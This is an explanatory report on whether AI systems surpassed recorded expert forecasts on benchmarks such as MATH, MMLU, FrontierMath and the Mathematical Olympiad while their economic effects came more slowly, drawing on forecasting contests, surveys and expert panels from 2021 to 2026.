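# Did AI outrun expert forecasts in code, mathematics and media while its economic effects lagged?

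## The claim and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that deals with tasks people do by thinking, such as writing a program, proving a theorem or drawing a picture from a description. Much of its recent progress has come from large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues. This lets them answer questions and write code. Related systems make images, video, speech and music.

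People who follow the field often say that AI systems passed measurable tests in code, mathematics and media earlier than specialists had predicted, while effects on the economy as a whole came more slowly than expected. Forecasting contests held in 2021 and 2022 made the first claim well known. In *Language models surprised us*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) argued that progress had surprised both researchers and experienced forecasters. Todd (2026) makes the same argument about the eighteen months to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The second claim is based on national productivity figures, in which economists have found little sign of AI so far. Hanania accepts both claims in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He grants that those who forecast very fast improvement were right, and finds the lack of disruptive change more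 puzzling because of it.

Either half of the claim could be true without the other. Testing whether AI outran forecasts requires forecasts written down before the results came in, because people tend to misremember what they expected once they know what happened. The first half is true if, across a fair sample of specialists' recorded forecasts, results came earlier or scores were higher than expected more often than chance would explain. If results fell short of the forecasts about as often as they beat them, the first half is false, however impressive the systems are.

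### Two meanings of "lagged"

The second half of the claim is harder to define because "lagged" has two meanings that people often confuse. It can mean *slower than capabilities*, as when AI could do some kind of work in one year but output or employment changed only years later. It can also mean *slower than predicted*, as when someone forecast an effect of a certain size by a certain date and no effect that large had appeared by then.

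AI's economic effects can lag behind its capabilities or behind forecasts. Suppose an economist predicted in 2022 that AI would handle most routine programming by 2025 but would have no effect on national productivity before 2035. If the programming forecast comes true and the productivity figures for 2026 show no effect, the effect has lagged behind the capability, but the economist has been right so far. If the effect then appears in 2030, it will have come five years after the capability but still earlier than forecast. A lag behind capabilities is almost inevitable for any new technology, so finding one tells us little. A lag behind forecasts would be more interesting, and testing for one requires recorded economic forecasts.

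Some of those forecasts allowed for a delay in economic effects, so a slow start would not count against them. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others what they expected to happen to growth and work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some of the economists point to electrification, cars and personal computers, which were in widespread use for decades before productivity rose.

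Investors may have expected something else. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, had warned that productivity gains from AI are taking longer than expected and that markets may have to reprice. That is a lag in the second sense, but it is hard to test without knowing who expected what and by when, and share prices don't include a date or growth figure that anyone could later check.

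### Writing forecasts down and scoring them

The tests in the first half are mostly benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks suit forecasting well because a person can predict the score on a given date and check it later. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Forecasts about it are then hardly worth making, because scores have little room to rise. On a test with a maximum of 100, a forecast of 97 can be too low by at most three points.

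The usual summary of a group's forecasts is the median, which has half of the forecasts above it and half below. A single forecaster can also give a range, in percentiles. If her 90th percentile for next year's best score on a mathematics test is 60, she is giving a 10% chance to anything higher. A score of 75 would then be a surprise, but it wouldn't prove bad judgement, since about one in ten results should exceed her 90th percentile. If half of them do, she has been expecting too little progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also cautions that a single miss may be chance.

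Every forecast needs an outcome to be scored against, called its resolution, and rules for scoring it that are written in advance. Small choices in these rules can decide who was right. For example, the rules might count the problems that the best single system solves, or all the problems that any system has ever solved, and the second count is always at least as high.

Making a forecasting question's rules precise enough to apply also tends to narrow the question. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" on the forecasting website Metaculus. Its rules reduce parity to performance on exam problems in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor think this definition is so diluted that the answer would reveal little about AI's effects.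 In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and its human authors checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suspect that forecasting sites give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions because narrow targets are easier to hit.

The test also depends on whose forecasts are used. Superforecasters are people with a tested record of very accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions, and Karger and colleagues note that the term comes from research in that setting. It is uncertain whether their skill carries over to AI. AI researchers know the systems but seldom have a forecasting record, and Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise on human-level AI.

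It helps to compare expert forecasts with trend extrapolation, which continues the past rate of change and involves no judgement about the future. If the best score on a test rose by ten points a year for three years, the forecast for the next year is another ten points. This method will miss any breakthrough or plateau, but a forecaster who does worse than the extrapolation has added nothing to it. The comparison also separates surprises caused by faster progress from those caused by experts expecting a slowdown. In the second case, results beat the experts' forecasts but stay on the old trend.

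Forecasters commonly use the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. It is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The example below uses an invented forecaster and three questions.

| Question, for the end of the year | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
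| Will an AI system score above 80% on a certain mathematics test? | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Will half of a certain firm's programmers use AI daily? | 30% | Yes | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| Will national output per hour rise by more than 4%? | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The average is 0.54 ÷ 3, or 0.18. This is better than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by saying 50% every time, despite one bad miss that accounts for nine-tenths of the total. With only three questions, a single different outcome could have reversed that result.

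The Brier score also doesn't show the direction of an error. If she had given daily use at the firm a 70% chance and it hadn't happened, she would have received the same score of 0.49 for expecting too much instead of too little. A poor Brier score on AI questions is therefore not evidence that AI outran forecasts unless the forecasters also expected too little.

### Feasibility, adoption and effect: the case of software

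Much of the confusion between the claim's two halves comes from treating feasibility, adoption and economic effect as one event. A task is feasible for AI when a well-resourced laboratory could build a system to do it, whether or not anyone uses the system for that task. Adoption occurs when a person, team or firm decides to use it. Economic effect is the resulting change in output, prices, pay or jobs. Sarma and colleagues draw much the same distinction, and note that an AI researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

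Writing software with AI becomes feasible, in a loose sense, when a laboratory can give a model a written specification and get back a working program. Karger and colleagues set a higher bar in the scenarios they gave to forecasters. A capability counts only if AI can do the job as cheaply and reliably as people do today, and one of the markers is completing half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. The stricter definition gives a later date even when everyone agrees on what the systems can do.

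A capable model has to be built into a product before programmers come to rely on it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan describes the language model as the invention, a code editor with AI built in as the product, and individuals making simple apps as the early adopters. Deeper adaptation comes later. In the essay, he and Kapoor add that adoption means use rather than availability. A firm can buy a licence for every programmer and find that most of them open the tool once a week, so counting users may suggest far more adoption than counting hours of use.

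An imaginary bank illustrates why a new AI capability can take years to raise productivity. In year 0, a laboratory demonstrates that a model can write the routine code the bank needs. Turning the model into a usable product takes another year. The bank's lawyers and security staff then spend a year deciding what the tool may access or change, and its programmers spend most of the following year learning which suggestions to trust. They now write code faster, but the bank releases no more software than before because testing and approval still take as long as they did. Output per hour of work rises only after managers reorganise those steps in year 5.

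Economists would look for the combined effect of many such changes in two measures. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the growth in output that neither more labour nor more capital accounts for, so a firm that only buys more machines can raise labour productivity without raising total factor productivity. Both can change for reasons unrelated to technology, since firms run people and machines harder in some years than in others. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, therefore prefers a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of the business cycle from the headline figure.

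A large productivity gain in one occupation can have a small effect on national output. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that programmers produce 2% of national output, use AI for half of their work, and produce 50% more per hour on that half. National output then rises by 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5%. Spread over five years, that is a real gain of about 0.1 percentage points a year, but it would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the figures.

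People who expect larger economic effects from AI assume that it is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions, as electricity did. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), adds that such technologies contribute significantly to productivity growth for many years. This makes the early evidence hard to interpret, because a general-purpose technology could at first have much the same small effect on national economic figures as a useful but minor tool.

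Karger and colleagues describe forecasts of AI's economic effects as joint forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how it will spread. When such a forecast fails, the failure alone does not show which part was wrong. To address this, the researchers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then asked each respondent how likely each scenario was and what economic growth would be under it.

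### What gets into the record

Even with clear terms, the available forecasts and results are a biased sample, because people remember surprises better than forecasts that were about right. Hanania mentions a long record of predictions that AI would never do some particular thing, which it then did. But a prediction of "never" can be proven wrong at any time and has no date on which it is proven right, and people rarely write about the ones that haven't failed yet. It is better to use every question from a contest or survey, including those about milestones that AI missed.

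Benchmarks have their own selection bias. Their builders tend to choose areas where they expect progress worth tracking, and they need tasks whose answers can be marked without dispute. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical marking tilts benchmarks toward clear-cut tasks and away from messier real work. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay goes further, arguing that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble the complex work that defines a profession. Answers are also easiest to verify in code and mathematics, and in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* the economist Robin Hanson finds it plausible that this is why AI has gained fastest there. Rapid gains across many benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about work that no benchmark covers. Builders also bias benchmarks in the opposite direction, because they prefer tests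 that current systems fail and drop the ones that saturate, so the newest benchmark usually shows AI near the bottom of the scale.

Some predictions can't be scored. "AI will transform the economy," for example, has no date or threshold. Sarma and colleagues note that most past predictions about the arrival of human-level AI were informal, with vague targets and no systematic tracking. It is also risky to infer specific forecasts from people's broader views. Epoch AI points out that someone can think human-level AI is far off without predicting slow gains on benchmarks. These problems mainly affect the claim that economic effects lagged, because economic transformation, unlike a benchmark result, isn't reported as a score.

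In 2023, Ajeya Cotra urged researchers to register forecasts of what language models would be able to do, both on benchmarks and in the real world, and remarked that they rarely did so. The specialists whom AI supposedly outran are therefore mostly those who entered a contest or answered a survey, and there is little record of what their colleagues expected at the time.

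## Forecasting contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks and ran it on Hypermind, a platform whose professional forecasters earn more when their probabilities are more accurate. For each benchmark, they gave a central estimate and a full probability distribution for the best score any system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, with more money for the later dates.

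Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH, built by Steinhardt's own research group, consists of competition problems for secondary-school students, and the system has to produce each answer itself instead of picking one from a list. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, from secondary school to postgraduate level. The other two test vision. In Something Something v2, the system identifies what is happening in short videos, and in adversarial CIFAR-10, it classifies small pictures slightly altered to fool it.

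| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (altered pictures) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best system of 2021 solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. Many forecasters thought a score above 20% in 2022 extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI. The results on both MATH and MMLU were far into the upper tail of the forecasts, so the forecasters were overconfident as well as too low. They missed by less on the two vision benchmarks and had given both outcomes a reasonable chance. Progress on the altered pictures, the only one of the four benchmarks that measures resistance to deliberate interference, was slower than forecast.

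The MATH figure depends partly on timing. Google published its 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Until then the record was about 7%. If Steinhardt had set the deadline one day earlier, his forecasters would have been almost six points too high, and people would have cited MATH as a case of AI falling short. But the surprise would only have been delayed until the next year's scoring, since the same forecasters had expected a score of 52% in June 2025, which Minerva nearly reached three years early.

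The forecasters may have been careless, or Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide a spread they could enter, may have hindered them. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider spread would have brought the MMLU result inside his range, but he didn't think it would have done the same for MATH. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, to predict MATH scores for 2026 without a limit on the spread. Google's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

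Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, but he had no recorded forecasts to prove it. He relied on informal conversations, his own surprise at how high the Hypermind numbers were, and a comment to his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what the systems could do. A year later he partly reversed his view. *The AI Risk Spectrum* repeats the claim that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did.

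### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, he describes how he and his research group spent an hour listing considerations, looking up figures, making a first forecast, arguing about it and revising it.

In June 2023, the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. He had therefore slightly overestimated progress on MATH and somewhat underestimated it on MMLU, but neither result was far from the middle of his range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* presents this round as another underestimate, which is true of his MMLU forecast but not of his MATH forecast.

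Other forecasters also expected too much on MATH that year. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, a question about the same date, the crowd's median forecast was 76.3%, and the result was just below the lower quartile of 70.71%. The researchers who set the record had adapted GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to mathematics. They also had a method that improved performance by about another 10%, but the forecasting rules excluded the training data it used. If the rules had allowed that method, the score would probably have passed the crowd's median.

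Hypermind's forecasters did worse. Their fairly narrow range for MATH included the actual result, but the MMLU result fell far outside their forecast for the second year running. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt said publicly that this looked too low, because he estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. Part of the error therefore came from not keeping up with published results, rather than from misjudging how fast the field would move.

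After this round, Steinhardt concluded that experts could forecast AI quite well when they wrote down numbers and had some incentive to be right. He acknowledged that experts who volunteer a forecast may be better at it than those who don't. His own good record is based on two questions.

### The Metaculus tournament

Two language-model benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about AI in general. A Metaculus tournament that the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 had a larger set of 111 questions, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. They covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of research papers in various parts of the field, and economic indicators such as the stock-market value of technology companies.

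The analyst tested for bias by checking whether the outcomes were spread evenly over the percentiles of the forecasts. They were across all 69 questions together, but the individual categories showed errors in opposite directions. The forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and publications. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

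The analyst noticed that this pattern resembles the common account, in which AI does better than expected on tests and worse than expected everywhere else, but gave reasons to distrust the resemblance. The computing questions were partly about the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. Counts of new papers over six months may reflect conference dates more than the growth of the field. Most of the questions also resolved before, or very soon after, OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The economic indicators track share prices and the weight of technology firms in a stock index, not productivity or jobs, so the tournament barely tests whether AI's economic effects lagged.

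The forecasts weren't very good overall. They averaged 0.701 on Metaculus's logarithmic score, which gives zero for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, while the average for all such questions on the site was 2.17. When the forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic, with outcomes falling below the 10th percentile of their forecasts more often than between the 10th and the 50th. Metaculus's analysis of all its own AI questions was more favourable. It reported a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions, a little better than the 0.25 that constant 50% forecasts would get, and objected to critics who had called this close to chance.

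An earlier analysis, from July 2021, had found weak signs of the opposite bias, with the Metaculus crowd expecting more AI progress than occurred. A commenter on Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective* cited this as a reason not to change one's mind much over a few striking misses. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not enough to strongly outweigh the earlier finding. His view seems about right for the evidence of 2022. Forecasters underestimated progress on well-known language benchmarks, but they showed no general tendency to underestimate AI progress.

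### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They were either superforecasters or experts in one of these subjects. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but another of the institute's posts in the same series reverses the numbers. Participants could earn money for accuracy and for persuading one another. Most of the headline questions concern events decades away, but by mid-2025 the institute could score 38 near-term ones.

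Four of these were about AI results. Three were about the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages. The fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which secondary-school students attempt six hard problems. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The probabilities in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

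| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected less than happened, and the superforecasters were further off on every line. It is unclear, though, what the first three lines measure. The institute calls them probabilities of "the achieved outcomes", which could mean a score at least as high as the actual one or a score within some band around it. A figure of 9.3% is a bad miss if it means "at least this score", but even a forecaster whose central guess was exactly right might have given only 10% to a narrow band around it.

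Other records suggest that the table's 21.4% for MATH isn't simply the probability experts gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. Steinhardt put the AI experts' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at a score of 95%. The outcome on Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which covered results up to the start of 2025, was 94.8%. On those numbers, the experts gave a score that high only a little over a 5% chance. The institute may have used a range that included lower scores, averaged individual forecasts that differed widely, or settled the question on a different best score. It reports that scores were significantly higher than the participants anticipated, so the direction of the error is clear, but its size is less certain.

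It is tempting to treat the table as four separate failures and multiply the probabilities. For the superforecasters this gives

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031,

or about 3 in 100,000, roughly the chance of fifteen heads in a row from a fair coin. The experts' figures give about 1 in 500. But the multiplication is only valid if the four outcomes have nothing to do with each other, and in fact large language models produced all of them.

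A superforecaster might give a 5% chance to rapid progress in language models generally, and think that if it comes, each of the three test scores has a 90% chance and the gold medal a 40% chance. Her probability for all four together is then about 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 1.5%, which is closer to the chance of six heads in a row than of fifteen. Her probability for each outcome on its own can still match the table exactly, because she also allows some chance of a high score without rapid progress. Her mistake was the 5%, which made her forecasts worse on all four questions. Errors in different contests shouldn't be treated as independent either, since MATH and MMLU were also in Steinhardt's contest.

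Stale information and memories of past disappointments may have contributed to the superforecasters' caution. Minerva appeared just as their first forecasts were due, and many of them missed it. In that round, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, when the record had just reached 50%. They later raised their forecasts, but not by enough. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, recalled that many of his colleagues suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype as before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Astral Codex Ten's 2023 blog post *The Extinction Tournament* includes his account and also notes that the superforecasters underestimated spending. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but by 2023 a leak had put GPT-4's cost at $63 million. Forecasters in the Metaculus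 tournament, by contrast, expected too much growth in computing power, though that is a different measure from training cost.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, despite discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views on the larger questions after four months. The groups had been closer to begin with on near-term AI questions. The AI experts generally expected capabilities somewhat earlier than the other participants did, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

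The experts, however, were not representative of their professions. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among those he dealt with. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about powerful AI is common. People who take powerful AI seriously may well forecast faster progress than their colleagues.

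The climate questions are another reason not to credit the experts with special insight. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts forecast more technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all scored questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

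Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat trend extrapolation, or even the simpler assumption that nothing would change. The median of all their forecasts was much better than a typical individual's and perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but it still didn't beat the trend. This result is embarrassing for forecasters, but it doesn't show that AI stayed on trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on both. For the MATH benchmark, however, assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts.

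### Bets on an Olympiad gold medal

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, also disagreed publicly about the Olympiad. They had argued in November 2021 about how predictable AI progress is, and Christiano set down the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

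Christiano and Yudkowsky had staked only their credibility, and Christiano calculated how much each stood to gain. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so if an AI won gold, someone who had trusted them equally might now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If no AI won, the same person would give Christiano only about 1.1 times the weight, since he had put the chance of that outcome at 92% and Yudkowsky at 84%. Christiano later withdrew this as advice to onlookers because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question. He did commit to revising a broader forecast of his own. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, from 25% to about 40%.

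In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Math Olympiad. The terms were in some doubt because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025". Christiano explained in a comment on the betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant a system built before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky won and gets credit for being less surprised than Christiano, although he too had stated a probability well below one half.

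Some people had expected the medal. When that market opened in 2022, one trader reported pushing its price down from 58% to 40%, still far above any forecast the institute's participants gave later that year. Such an early price may reflect only a few people betting the site's own currency. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go higher than Yudkowsky's 16%. In 2023, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* reported a bet made with real money. The 2.3% and 8.6% forecasts came from two particular groups, and the people building such systems may have been less surprised than either.

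Luck also played a part. Christiano had raised his estimate after looking at past papers, because how hard the problems are for a machine varies a good deal from year to year and an AI would have four chances at an easy set. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) judged the five solved problems no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth much harder than any AI had solved. Five solutions were just enough for gold. If a second problem had been as hard as the sixth, both systems would probably have missed gold, and the forecasters who gave AI a few percent chance of winning it would have looked sensible for at least another year.

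## Forecasts of AI test scores made since late 2024

By late 2024, anyone forecasting AI test scores could allow for the earlier misses on MATH and MMLU, and people who followed AI closely seem to have done so. Some of their benchmark forecasts for 2025 were too low and one was too high, but most were not far off. Established experts who joined a separate panel later that year still made forecasts that were too low.

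### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In December 2024 AI Digest, a website about AI progress, began asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to analyse the answers. Five questions were about benchmarks related to AI research.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
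|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 programming problems from real projects | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

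On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code the system starts with and 1 is a baseline set by human experts.

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The median was seven points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low for Cybench. For OSWorld, Epoch AI originally recorded a result of 66.3%, and the later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecast's error to almost 13 points. OSWorld's maintainers also replaced or changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result come from rather different tests.

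The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterward was about 10% above it. The median of all the forecasts almost matched the result. The 24% was also OpenAI's own measurement. In Epoch AI's tests, which decided the result, o3 never scored above 18.7%, so forecasters who extrapolated from 24% started too high.

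The RE-Bench result has a similar weakness because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which attempted only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks a rival model, either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, might have scored higher. If so, the median forecast was too low after all.

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI used these explanations to guess why the forecasts were wrong. On Cybench, many reasoned from the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies not to publish high scores, because a model that does well on a hacking test invites scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents whose forecasts were too high argued sensibly that companies were training their models for that benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI finds it slightly puzzling that they were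 wrong. The many models it has run had together solved 87% of the problems, about six points more than the best single model.

More than a third of respondents also gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges contained the result, though only 70% did for Cybench. This count may use the older OSWorld figure, which was nearer the median. Hypermind's forecasters in 2022 had been both too low and overconfident, but the AI Digest respondents made neither mistake, at least on benchmarks.

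Respondents did worse on questions that depended on more than a test score. Three of these were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Most of the error comes from the weapons question, where respondents doubted that a model could give much help to someone with only basic training. Respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern.

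### How far the respondents stand for experts

AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so the sample was self-selected. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but only around 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) by 2030. Epoch AI suspects they were more optimistic about near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world.

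Their results therefore can't show that specialists in general had learned to forecast AI. Even if the most bullish people available were about right, the survey gives only weak evidence that everyone else's forecasts were too low. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the second group scored slightly better, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

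The AI Futures Project's staff, among the best-known advocates of short timelines, also did well. According to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 ranked forecasters, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo was 8th of the 138 who answered before o3. These results cover only the staff members who agreed to have their names shown. Vollmer's worst result relative to the other forecasters was on SWE-bench Verified, while Larsen's and Kokotajlo's were on RE-Bench. Each had forecast too high a score on that benchmark.

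### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel with much stronger credentials in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who make forecasts every month. The panel consists of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, mostly at leading universities, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

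In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which covers the first three rounds, experts from four professions, including economists and industry staff, gave much the same forecasts. Differences between the professions were statistically significant in 32 of 408 comparisons, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The public expected less progress than the experts on most questions. When superforecasters differed from the experts, they usually expected less progress too.

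The panel's first clear miss was in programming. *LiveCodeBench Pro* is a benchmark of programming contest problems, and when its creators introduced it, the best model solved none of the hard ones without outside tools. In November and December 2025, the median expert on the panel forecast a best score on the hard problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

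The miss is smaller than it sounds because the test had only 15 hard problems in that quarter, as a reader pointed out in a comment, so each is worth almost seven points. The median forecast was equivalent to solving two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, and three different problems between them. By the reader's count, GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI models had already solved. Todd, a member of the panel, gives a higher best score of 53% by the end of 2025, or eight problems out of 15. The size of the error depends on which score is used, but with either one the experts' median forecast was too low within weeks of their answering.

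FrontierMath is a better test because it has many more problems, and the experts' forecasts for it were also poor. Only 23% of them expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most members, forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026. AI had passed that score by the end of 2025 and, by his account, reached 94% in September 2026. Months before the panel existed, self-selected readers of AI Digest had given a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025. The typical panel member expected a lower score than that for the end of 2026.

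The panel had seen these results by spring 2026, but its forecasts still seem to have been too cautious. Its members forecast the 80% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

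That was above the public's median and just short of the other two, with more than seven months to go. The experts could still turn out right, but only if progress almost stopped. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December would require a doubling about every seven months, but METR's record had doubled in less than three weeks. A single new model can produce a jump like that, so it is weak evidence of the long-run rate. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

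On a related question, superforecasters expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or the public (2037). In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been more cautious than experts and further off on every AI question, so their caution evidently varies.

### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

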